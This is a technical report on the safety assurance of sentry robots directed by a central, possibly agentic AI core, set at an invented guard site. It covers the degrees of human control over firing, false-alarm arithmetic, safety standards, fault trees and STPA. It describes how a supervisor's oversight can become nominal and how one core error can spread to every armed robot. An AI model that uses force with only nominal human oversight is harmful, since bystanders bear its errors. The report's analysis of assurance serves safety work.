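# Autonomous sentry robots run by a central AI system: safety and assurance before deployment

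## What a centrally controlled sentry robot is

A sentry robot is a fixed or mobile machine that watches a place, detects people or objects and can respond. It may turn on a floodlight, give a spoken warning or call a guard, and armed models can open fire. The best-known examples are the gun turrets that South Korea and Israel developed for their borders in the 2000s. Those turrets sent alerts to a control room, where soldiers decided what to do.

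In a centrally controlled system, a central AI system called the core takes over much of the work of that room. It combines sensor data from several robots, interprets it and directs the robots. The core may be agentic, meaning that it pursues a goal over many steps, chooses its own actions and tools and often keeps memory. A person, the supervisor, monitors the robots and can approve, refuse or stop an action. Somebody has to judge whether such a system is safe enough before it goes into use, and the answer depends heavily on how the work is divided between the machines and a person.

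This report uses an invented guard site as an example, and all of the site's figures are assumptions. Twelve robots, one core and one supervisor guard a compound. An encounter occurs each time a robot detects a person and the system must classify that person. The system has an average of 500 encounters a day with harmless people, or roughly one every three minutes, day and night. An intruder comes once every 30 days, so there are 15,000 harmless encounters for each intruder. A program that labelled everybody harmless would be right about 99.993% of the time and would miss every intruder.

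### From detection to response

Five steps lie between the first glimpse of a person and whatever the robot does about it. At the invented site the work divides like this:

| Step | Robot | Core | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Cameras and heat sensors pick up a person | Merges sightings from several robots into one track | Usually nothing |
| Classify | At most a rough label, such as "person" or "animal" | Labels the person harmless or a threat | Can look at the picture and disagree |
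| Warn | Plays the message or turns on a light | Chooses the moment and the robot | Can speak through the robot |
| Authorise | Waits | Recommends a response | Approves or refuses |
| Respond | Carries out the action | Coordinates the other robots | Can stop the action |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) divides the work of defensive weapons in much the same way, into detection, identification, prioritisation and engagement. Warning matters more for a sentry than for a missile defence, because a person can hear a warning and turn back. The table has no row for prioritisation, but when three encounters are open at once, the core has to choose which one the supervisor sees first and how it is labelled. The core therefore influences authorisation even where the supervisor makes every final decision.

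### How much a person controls

Most of the argument about armed robots concerns authorising the use of force, and people use two sets of terms for it. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classifies robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the robot can use force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can select a target and fire by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input.

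The US military has its own terms, which it sets out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. (The directive covers weapons only, so an unarmed sentry robot falls outside it.)

- A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once somebody activates it, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator.
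- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can override. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes the 2012 wording, under which such a weapon needs no more human input after activation. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) confirms that the newer definition still includes this type.

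Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "semi-autonomous" roughly to "in the loop" and "operator-supervised" to "on the loop". "Fully autonomous" commonly describes a weapon that nobody supervises while it runs. Approvals and legal duties differ for each degree of autonomy. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the wording may change soon.

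If a robot fires only at targets the core has picked, the current directive's definition of an operator means that the robot and the core have to count as one weapon system, which is autonomous unless a supervisor selects the targets. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 edition referred to a "human operator" and the current one only to an "operator", although by its definition an operator is still a person. Considered alone, the robot seems semi-autonomous because it doesn't select its own targets, but the core is not a person and so cannot be the operator.

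It can be unclear whether a human or the weapon selects the targets. Human Rights Watch classes a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. Supervision can be that limited on simpler weapons too. Human Rights Watch calls C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, automatic and not fully autonomous. Yet the robotics writer Peter Singer, whom it quotes, said a C-RAM operator has half a second to veto, and thought few operators would challenge the machine's judgement anyway. The same doubt applies to a system that is formally semi-autonomous because a supervisor must press "approve", if the supervisor approves whatever comes up.

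A person with more time can also make the wrong decision. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to SIPRI, the ship's combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew mistook it for an attacking fighter.

How much control a human keeps can depend on policy as much as engineering. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. The drones are linked by software called Lattice, and they can recognise and track targets and coordinate with each other under one operator. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. So a drone that could run as an autonomous weapon reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous one. Anyone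 assessing such a system should take the autonomous capability into account, because an order or a software setting may be all that prevents its use.

### Independent robots, shared data, one core

Suppose a delivery driver at the invented site walks along the fence and passes four robots.

If the robots are independent, each one detects and classifies the man separately. The low sun blinds one camera, and that robot labels him a threat. The other three have a clear view of him but cannot share it. The supervisor gets up to four messages and has to work out that they are all about the same man. However, independent robots keep working when the network fails, and a broken camera or computer affects only one robot, although twelve copies of one program will tend to make the same mistakes.

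If the robots share data but still decide for themselves, a robot that sees only part of the scene can use its neighbours' views, and the robots can recognise a driver as the same person as he moves from camera to camera. However, one robot's wrong report also spreads to the others. Two robots can also draw different conclusions from the same data, so the designers need a rule for choosing between them, and the testers have to test that rule as well as the robots.

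A single core keeps one track of the driver, one label for him and one record of why it chose that label. The core can run on a far bigger computer than a robot can carry. It can send the nearest robot to speak to him and leave the others at their posts, and engineers can correct a known fault in one place. But a wrong label reaches all four robots at once, and no other machine has assessed the driver independently. Each robot also needs a safe state, the condition it enters when it detects a fault or loses contact with the core. Trophy, an Israeli system that protects armoured vehicles from missiles, has a version of this. SIPRI reports that published details suggest Trophy shuts down on an unmanned vehicle if it loses contact with its remote operator. Shutting down a sentry robot is probably safe for the delivery driver, but the robot then stops guarding the site.

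The strongest reason to accept that drawback is that one person cannot follow twelve video feeds for long. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) points out that people struggle to control several systems at once even outside combat, and counts this in favour of letting a border robot fire without waiting for permission. Human Rights Watch drew the opposite lesson from a similar observation. In tests in 2012, a single operator with a laptop and a radio commanded a swarm of drones. Many experts thought it implausible that one person could effectively oversee dozens of aircraft, and the organisation concluded that such a swarm could in practice run with nobody in the loop. Both are right about the limits of attention. A core reduces the supervisor's load by summarising, but a supervisor who sees only summaries depends on the core to detect its own errors.

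Definitions written for single weapons don't fit sentry robots run by a central AI system well. According to Just Security, autonomy may in future lie mainly in a network of connected platforms rather than in any one weapon.

### From ship guns to border turrets

The oldest weapon still in use that is related to the sentry robot is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships by shooting down missiles at close range. The US Navy first installed one in 1980, according to Human Rights Watch. According to SIPRI, the control system checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. It fires only at objects that are heading for the ship within a set range of speeds, and the crew can adjust the limits. Radar can measure all of this, and very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile.

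People at a fence are a much harder case, because a lost hiker and an attacker walk at the same pace. By 2017 SIPRI had found only three models of what it calls robotic sentry weapons: South Korea's SGR-A1 (development completed in 2006), Israel's Sentry Tech (2007) and South Korea's Super aEgis II (2010). All three recognised people mainly by heat and movement, so they could not tell a civilian from a soldier. None had a central AI system in the modern sense. SIPRI suggested that "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" would be a more accurate name, because their autonomy was mostly used for surveillance.

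Sentry Tech turrets stand along Israel's border with Gaza and signal movement to a distant facility, where soldiers assess the data and decide whether to fire. Cameras, radar and drones send data to the same soldiers, so people already controlled the system centrally. An Israeli commander quoted by Human Rights Watch said the army would keep a man in the loop "at least in the initial phases of deployment".

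Sources disagree about whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. A spokesperson for its maker, Samsung Techwin, said in 2010 that the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically. But the journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers reported an automatic mode, and Velez-Green lists a university report for the US Office of Naval Research and several news outlets that agreed. He also cites the head of the Samsung team, who said in 2007 that a human "should" make the decision to shoot, and reads this as a sign that the robot could make it. This is weak evidence, since an engineer describing a strict design rule might use the same word. It is also unclear how many of the later reports had a source of their own. Velez-Green concluded that nobody outside could be sure. The later SIPRI survey does not settle the question, since it reports only that the robot alerts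 an operator, who then takes control.

Accounts differ even on where the SGR-A1 was installed. Human Rights Watch says South Korea installed it along the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip between the two Koreas, for tests in 2010. Velez-Green wrote in 2015 that several units were reportedly operational. SIPRI says that South Korea never deployed it inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there, and that the model had been retired by 2017. SIPRI's account is consistent with tests along the edge of the zone but not with a working deployment inside it.

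According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy. This claim matters more for safety than either dispute. If it is true, the robot relied on people's location instead of really classifying them. That might be defensible where no harmless person can walk in. At the invented site, it would produce 500 false hostile classifications a day, meaning encounters in which the system classifies a harmless person as a threat.

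DODAAM designed the Super aEgis II to carry out every step itself, including the spoken warning. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers worried it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a choice of three modes, with a human in, on or out of the loop. In the strictest mode, an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire, and must then give the command. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* correctly describes it as a machine that can detect and fire at people autonomously, though DODAAM says every customer has chosen the strictest mode.

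More recent turrets do use AI, but mainly against drones. In 2024 the Pentagon tested the Bullfrog, a machine gun with computer vision, and in 2025 Ukraine unveiled the Sky Sentinel turret, which had reportedly shot down an attack drone without human input. Some newer sentries can also walk. The US Army tested a four-legged robot with a rifle in Saudi Arabia in 2024. The US border agency has been developing legged robots as "mobile sentry devices", and the Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* recommends binding rules before the robots move from testing to deployment.

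In August 2026 Sankaet Pathak, who runs the San Francisco company Foundation, proposed using its humanoid robot, Phantom, as a border sentry. Fox News' *Humanoid robots could patrol southern border, CEO pitches* (2026) reports the proposal, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance* (2026) reproduces that report. Pathak said he had shown Phantom to officials of the Department of Homeland Security. He wants it to patrol rough ground on the southern border and flag possible crossings, and a human would then decide what to do. He would arm the robots if the government asked. A spokesperson for the department said it had no non-contractual agreements, pilots or active prime contracts with Foundation.

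Accounts of who initiated the plan changed as the story spread. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border* (2026) described it as a company's proposal, while the headline of Wilkins (2026), *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*, attributed it to the department. The summary under that headline described any contracts as "a ways off". Foundation does have $24 million in research contracts with other customers, involving the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions*. NextGenDefense reported that the company has also said Phantom would not get full autonomy in combat decisions.

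Pathak is the only source in the Fox News report for what Phantom can recognise, and he describes robots that report to officers but doesn't mention a central AI that directs them. The location also matters. Velez-Green, who defended armed robots in the DMZ, said a weapon with a human only on the loop would do more harm than good at the border between the United States and Mexico, because most people who cross it are no military threat.

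### What an assurance case contains

Engineers use an assurance case to show that a system like the one at the invented site is safe. Makers' statements and press reports cannot show this. An assurance case consists of claims about the system's safety, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two.

A claim for the invented site might read: "Under the stated operating conditions, the system classifies harmless people as threats no more often than the agreed limit." Operating conditions are the places, weather, light, people and tasks for which somebody claims the system is safe. Without them, no test could count for or against the claim. A large claim like this normally depends on smaller ones about the cameras, the core, the link between the two, and the supervisor.

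The evidence comes largely from test and evaluation, in which testers collect data on how the system behaves and judge it against stated criteria. For example, they might record 10,000 encounters with volunteers and find very few errors.

The argument has to include a reason to treat those 10,000 encounters as evidence about next January. The volunteers may all have been adults who walked past in daylight, while the real visitors include children in hooded raincoats after dark. An engineer may have updated the core since the test. The figures may be accurate and still fail to support the claim, and a reader who looks only at the test results will not see the gap. The argument therefore has to be written down so that others can challenge it.

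The Department of Defense's directive has a similar requirement. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commanders intend, and either stop or ask an operator if it cannot. The directive's policy section gives no figure for "sufficient". It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so whoever writes the case for a particular site still has to find a number for its top-level claim.

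## Setting the safety requirement

How low that number has to be depends on how much harm a mistake can cause. Suppose the core at the invented site labels a delivery driver a threat. If the robots are unarmed, a floodlight comes on, a recorded voice tells him to stop, and a guard checks his papers, which delays him ten minutes. If the nearest robot is armed and opens fire, he may die. Because the same classification error can cause such different harm, armed and unarmed robots need different limits on it.

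The most obvious reason to demand more of the armed robot is that nobody can undo a death. There is also less time to correct a mistake. The supervisor can look at the picture, notice the parcel and cancel the alarm while the guard walks over, but a shot follows the command to fire almost immediately. Soldiers who work beside a dangerous machine have been trained and know where it is, whereas a driver, or a child who has wandered up to the fence, has no training and may not know that the guns exist. The core also has authority over twelve robots. A guard who is bad at judging people in hooded raincoats makes mistakes at one gate on his own shifts, but a core with the same weakness makes them at every gate on every shift, and if its maker sells it to a hundred sites, at all of those sites too.

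An unarmed robot still needs a safety requirement, because a heavy machine can knock somebody over and a false alarm can send an armed guard running towards a harmless person he expects to be dangerous.

### Why most alarms are false

Assume that the core detects 99% of intruders and makes a false hostile classification in 1 of every 1,000 harmless encounters. Both figures sound good. In a 30-day month the site has 15,000 harmless encounters and one intruder, which gives:

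- false alarms: 15,000 × 1/1,000 = 15
- real detections: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
- share of alarms that are real: 0.99 / (0.99 + 15) = about 6%

It is easy to read "99% detection" as "99% of alarms are real". But 99% is the share of intruders who set off an alarm, and the supervisor needs to know what share of alarms come from intruders. When intruders are this rare, the two numbers are far apart. Better detection barely helps, since even a core that caught every intruder would bring the share of real alarms only to 6.25%. Reducing the false alarms helps a great deal:

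| Harmless encounters classified as hostile | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 87% |

Performance at a real site would probably be worse than this. Intruders try to look like delivery drivers, so a detection rate measured on volunteers who don't may not hold. False alarms also fall more heavily on some people, because many of the 500 daily encounters involve the same people. If the core misclassifies a cleaner's mop as a rifle, it may do so every evening.

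With unarmed robots, 15 false alarms a month mean one wasted walk to the fence every two days, and the supervisor may stop looking closely as a result. If armed robots fired on the core's classification alone, they would shoot at 15 harmless people a month.

### One wrongful use of force in 100 years

Assume that the site's owner and the approving authority settle on at most one wrongful use of force in 100 years, where "wrongful" means against a harmless person. No calculation can produce that figure. It is a judgement about how much risk people may impose on drivers and cleaners in order to guard a compound, and others could reasonably choose 1,000 years or refuse to arm the robots at all. Once somebody has chosen it, the conversion is simple:

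- The site has 500 × 365 = 182,500 harmless encounters a year, or 18.25 million in a century. One wrongful use of force among them is about 5.5 in 100 million per encounter.
- A century has about 876,000 hours. One wrongful use of force in that time is about 1.1 in a million per hour.

At 1 error in 1,000, the core would make 18,250 false hostile classifications over the same century, and only one of them may end in force. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of Norwegian university lecture notes, defines the risk reduction factor as how many times less often a harmful event happens because of a protection. Here the factor has to be 18,250. Designers could cut the core's error rate by that factor, but they would more plausibly rely on layers of protection separate from the core.

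The target applies to one site. If a hundred sites each just meet it, about one wrongful use of force can be expected each year, so an organisation that plans to buy many systems should set a limit for all of them together. The target is also an average, so a system can meet it even if one fault could harm many people. Suppose that once in 1,200 years, a fault in the core makes all twelve robots fire at harmless people on the same night. That averages one wrongful use of force per 100 years, which meets the target. The owner therefore needs a second limit, on how many people a single fault can harm.

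Engineers then have to break the target down into requirements they can check. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm's designers wrote 20 requirements for finding a grasping point, touching the right place and applying the right force. Some of the requirements looked satisfactory in simulation, but tests on physical hardware then exposed gaps.

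### The target on the IEC 61508 scale

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical process. It has four safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the strictest. As Lundteigen explains, engineers use one of two measures of failure, depending on how often somebody or something needs the function:

| Level | Chance of failure each time, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
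|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 in a billion |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 to 100 in a billion |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1 to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 to 10 in a million |

A false hostile classification comes about every two days, so a function that stops the resulting shot belongs in the right-hand column. The site's target of 1.1 in a million per hour falls just inside level 1, the least strict. (A target of 115 years would just reach level 2.)

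The limit on killing people ends up at the bottom of the scale partly because a level applies to a single safety function, and a site can have many. Suppose each of twelve robots has its own device for blocking a wrongful shot, and the devices fail independently. To keep the site within the same overall limit, each device has to meet a limit twelve times as strict, at most 95 failures in a billion hours, which is level 3.

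The scale also fits some kinds of failure much better than others. Relays stick at random, and engineers can estimate how often from the records of thousands of similar relays. But if the core has never learned what a child in a hooded raincoat looks like at night, it may misidentify that child every time. Engineers call this a systematic failure because it comes from the design and recurs whenever the conditions do. The draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that nobody can, in general, put a probability on systematic failures, but it still allows a team that meets all its requirements to claim the target failure rate.

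A safety integrity level is therefore partly a measure of how carefully people have worked. Lundteigen gives this as a reason for using levels as well as failure rates, because a higher level brings stricter rules for hardware, software, tools and procedures. Most of the core's dangerous errors would be systematic, so the hourly figure is a rough guide to how demanding the target is. A level 1 certificate for the site's electronics would not show that the core recognises people well enough.

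### How MIL-STD-882 sets the rigour of the work

The same target fares worse under the American military's safety standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Engineers who follow it rate each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from frequent through probable, occasional and remote to improbable. A further probability level covers hazards that the designers have eliminated. Any accident that could kill someone is catastrophic. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk of high, serious, medium or low. A catastrophic hazard is high risk unless its probability is remote or lower.

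An appendix gives example figures, in which "frequent" means at least a 10% chance during the life of the item. If we also assume that the site's system stays in service for 20 years, a rate of one wrongful use of force per 100 years gives an 18% chance of at least one in that time. By the example figures, the hazard is frequent, and because it is also catastrophic, the risk is high. Lowering the risk to serious would require a chance below 1 in 1,000 over the 20 years, or about one wrongful use of force in 20,000 years. The two standards are compatible, because the IEC level grades a protective function and the American rating grades the danger that remains. But an owner who reported only the IEC result would make the danger seem much milder.

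For software, the American method replaces probability with the degree of control, because there is no good way to estimate how often a single software function will fail. Slides from a conference of the American defence-industry association NDIA describe the steps. Engineers start from an identified hazard and decide how much control the software has over it. They combine that control category with the hazard's severity to get a criticality index, which determines how rigorous the analysis and testing must be. They then use the results to reassess the risk, or take the risk level from the index if they don't complete that work.

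At the invented site, the ratings might look like this:

| Arrangement | Worst outcome | Software control | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed: the core turns on a floodlight by itself | Negligible | Autonomous | 4 |
| Unarmed: the core informs an armed guard, who decides | Catastrophic | Influential | 3 |
| Armed: a person must complete the command, and several independent safeguards can stop a wrongful shot | Catastrophic | Redundant fault tolerant | 2 |
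| Armed: the core commands, and an independent safeguard has time to intervene | Catastrophic | Semi-autonomous | 1 |
| Armed: the core commands, and nothing can intervene | Catastrophic | Autonomous | 1 |

("Semi-autonomous" has a different meaning here from the one in Directive 3000.09, where it concerns who selects the target.)

Index 4 requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires deeper testing and analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. The last two rows of the table have the same index, so a single chance to intervene doesn't reduce the work required when a mistake can kill. Several independent safeguards reduce it by only one index level. The second row shows why an unarmed robot isn't necessarily low-risk.

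The code analysis required at index 1 is a problem for a core based on machine learning. Engineers can read the code that runs a neural network, but the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and reading those doesn't reveal how it will respond to a raincoat. The hazard counts as high risk if the work required at index 1 is incomplete. Such an armed core would probably stay at high risk until the engineers and the approving authority agreed on a substitute for the code analysis, or somebody with enough authority accepted the risk.

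### What the current editions cover on machine learning

The latest edition listed in the standards catalogues is the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is the 2012 text with a first set of changes. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that those changes dealt with civilian harm, the main concern at a site where drivers walk past guns. They also report that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. As of October 2024, the group had not yet recommended whether to revise the standard, replace it with a civilian one or combine the two.

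In conference slides from 2023, Green noted that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning and that a revision was under way. A companion document, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*, helps engineers apply the standard to unmanned systems, but it can't replace a method for judging learned software. Army aviation had a similar problem. DSIAC's *Adpated Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a military webinar, described policies and regulations as "lacking detailed guidance" while the army was speeding up its adoption of AI.

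The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and Lundteigen reads it as not permitting AI. She thinks a learned system is hard to reconcile with several properties the standard requires, because training data defines its task only implicitly, nobody can check its program in the usual way, and it may behave unexpectedly if the data was incomplete. The standard's wording is somewhat softer than her summary suggests. Its table of software techniques lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation either way at level 1.

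The third edition takes a different approach. Under the draft, what matters is whether engineers have methods for showing that the software is safe, and a related technical report from 2024 defines three classes on that basis:

- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. The draft applies to it.
- Class II is AI for which existing standards are not enough, but for which engineers can identify other suitable methods. The draft applies together with an additional specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.
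- Class III is AI for which no adequate set of methods is known. The draft covers only the hardware that runs it.

A small neural network that distinguishes people from animals under fixed lighting might qualify for class II. An agentic core that interprets a scene and plans a response for twelve robots looks more like class III, although the maker could argue otherwise.

None of this is settled yet. Voting on the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) is scheduled to close on 13 November 2026, and publication is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The extra specification for class II was also unfinished in April 2026, when voting and comments closed on its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, which contains application examples. Farrell and colleagues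 consider the assurance of autonomous systems in general unresolved. They describe a trade-off between rule-based decision-making, which is often easier to verify, and machine learning, which typically copes better with large problems.

### Could a robot make fewer mistakes than a frightened guard?

All these figures measure the robots against a fixed limit. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed measuring them against people instead. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots would never behave perfectly in war but could behave better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It feels neither fear nor anger, and it can quickly combine information from many sensors. It may also avoid the human habit of interpreting new evidence to fit expectations, which Arkin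 mentions as a possible cause of the *Vincennes* disaster.

Arkin supported his low opinion of the human standard with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of the soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. The survey is good evidence that soldiers under stress behave badly, but weaker evidence about guards at a compound who see 500 harmless people a day. It does not give a rate of wrongful shootings for either group.

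His point about self-protection is the most persuasive, but it applies just as well to an unarmed robot. An unarmed robot can also approach a stranger, talk to him and risk being shot, and it can't shoot him by mistake. To justify the gun, one has to show that some intruders must be stopped by force before a guard can arrive, and that those cases are common enough to outweigh the wrongful shootings.

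Human Rights Watch replied to Arkin in 2012 that soldiers need judgement and compassion as well as accurate sensors. In its example, a frightened mother runs towards a soldier, shouting at her children to stop playing with toy guns. A human could recognise her fear and the children's game, while a robot might detect only running people and weapons. The example is less convincing now because current AI models can often describe such a scene correctly. But describing it correctly most of the time still falls far short of limiting wrongful uses of force to one in 18 million encounters.

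The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and punishing the machine makes no sense. The central AI may be able to keep a better record of its decisions than a frightened soldier can, which would help investigators find out what happened but not decide whom to hold responsible. This accountability problem would remain even if robots made fewer mistakes than people, so measuring error rates can't resolve it.

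Correlated error, by contrast, directly affects the comparison. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies military technology, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that people tend to make different mistakes in the same situation, whereas copies of one program all make the same mistake. Twelve guards might disagree about the man in the raincoat, and one might shout to the others to hold their fire. People's errors can be correlated too, since guards share training, prejudices and rumours, but a single software update can give every robot the same fault overnight.

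### A fair comparison with human guards

Testers would have to stage encounters to settle the dispute. Guard posts seldom log the thousands of real encounters that end peacefully, so records of shootings can't show what share of encounters end in one. Human guards and the core with its supervisor should face the same staged encounters under the same rules on the use of force. The cases should include a drunk man who ignores warnings, a worker carrying a long tool and an intruder who surrenders. Testers should count missed intruders as well as wrongful decisions to use force, since a guard who never fires would otherwise get a perfect score. They should also test human guards assisted by unarmed robots, because that is the realistic alternative to arming the robots.

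Fear is hard to reproduce in a test, and Arkin's case rests heavily on it. Volunteers who know that nobody will hurt them may stay much calmer than a guard on a dark night. Training ammunition that stings would help somewhat. If guards panic in reality but not in the test, the test will overstate how well people perform.

In an invented example, guards wrongly choose force 20 times in 10,000 staged encounters with harmless people, and the core does so 5 times. The core would appear to be safer than the guards on cases like these. But because testers choose difficult cases on purpose, the results would not mean that real guards shoot one visitor in 500, or show whether the core meets the 100-year target. Now suppose that ten of the encounters involved people in wheelchairs, and that all five of the core's errors were among those ten. If the guards' errors were spread evenly over all the visitors,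 replacing the guards with the core would make the site four times safer on average but far more dangerous for anyone in a wheelchair. Testers therefore have to report who the victims were as well as how many.

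## Tracing how a fault in the core reaches every robot

Before engineers can argue that wrongful shots will be rare enough, they have to work out how one could happen. In a hazard analysis, they name a harm, trace its possible causes, and look for ways to prevent or detect each one. At the invented site, one such harm is an armed robot shooting a delivery driver. Engineers can use a fault tree to work back from that harm to the failures behind it, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for commands that are unsafe even when no part has broken. The site needs both methods because a central AI system can cause harm in either way.

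### Working back from the shot

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the harm at the top of the page, puts its immediate causes underneath, then the causes of those, and stops at events simple enough for their probability to be estimated. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and with an AND gate if they all have to happen.

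At the invented site, an OR gate joins three ways for a robot to shoot the driver:

- The core labels him a threat and recommends force, the supervisor approves, and the interlock lets the shot through. (An interlock is a device or simple program, separate from the core, that blocks an action unless set conditions hold.)
- A command to fire reaches the robot although the supervisor never approved one, and the interlock lets the shot through.
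- The weapon fires without any command, because something mechanical or electrical has failed.

The core's mistake, the supervisor's approval and the interlock's failure sit under an AND gate, so the analyst can multiply them. Over a century the core makes 18,250 false hostile classifications. Assume that the supervisor wrongly approves force in 1 of every 100, and that the interlock misses 1 of every 200 wrongful shots that reach it:

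18,250 × 1/100 × 1/200 = about 0.9 wrongful shots a century

That barely meets the target of one a century and leaves almost no allowance for the other two branches. It also assumes that the supervisor and the interlock err independently of the core. If the supervisor mostly reads the core's summaries, and so approves 1 in 10 of its mistakes, the result rises to about 9 a century. If, in addition, the interlock permits a shot only at someone the core has labelled a threat, it can never block this error, and the result rises to 1,825 a century, or about 18 a year. The drawing still has three events under an AND gate, but the core's error now guarantees the interlock's failure.

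Analysts therefore look for a single cause shared by several branches, such as a common power supply, network, clock, map or set of training pictures. Farrell and colleagues describe one project that included this step, called dependent failure analysis, for a drone that inspects underground mines. The hazards ranged from flying too close to a wall to causing an explosion. The team focused on making the drone retrace its path and land by itself after a failure such as a lost signal.

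### Unsafe commands from working parts

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA because systems that depend on software can cause accidents even when every part works as designed. Analysts first state the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For each command, they look for circumstances that would make it unsafe and work out how those circumstances could arise.

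At the site, the supervisor controls the core, the core controls the robots, and sensor data travels back up the same chain. Analysts can see from the drawing that a direct video link would make the supervisor less dependent on the core's summaries. STPA then considers four ways for a command to be unsafe:

| Problem with the command | Example at the site |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The core doesn't send "stop" after a guard recognises the driver |
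| Somebody gives it when it causes harm | The core recommends force against the driver |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The supervisor's cancellation arrives after the shot |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Permission to fire at an intruder still holds when a cleaner walks into view |

For the last step, an analyst might describe an intruder and the driver approaching the same corner. The supervisor sees a clear picture of the intruder and approves force. A second later the two men pass behind a lorry, and the core, which follows people by position and speed, swaps their tracks. The robot acts on the approved track, which now belongs to the driver. The supervisor was right about the man in the picture, the interlock correctly confirmed an approval, and the core swapped tracks no more often than its specification allowed. A fault tree that covers only component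 failures would probably miss this. The remedy is a new rule that an approval lapses whenever the core may have lost track of the person.

STPA gives no probabilities, so it can't show whether the site meets its target. Both methods also depend on a complete drawing, which may be hard to get if the core consists of several AI agents, because some of the connections appear only while the system runs. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that engineers fix the interface between conventional components in advance, whereas one agent passes another whatever it generates at the time.

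### Errors in the shared picture

At least five kinds of fault in the core, or in its connections, can affect all twelve robots. The simplest is a shared recognition error. For example, the core may have learned from pictures in which a long dark object under someone's arm was nearly always a rifle, and the driver arrives in the rain with a furled umbrella. Four robots film him from different angles, but the same model processes all the footage and mistakes the umbrella for a rifle each time. The robots turn towards him and play the warning. The supervisor sees "threat, confirmed by four robots", although the confirmations all come from one model and so are not independent. A second recognition program, trained by other people on other pictures, might give a different result, or the supervisor might notice the umbrella in the original video. Otherwise, someone who reads the records may find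 that false alarms cluster on wet days.

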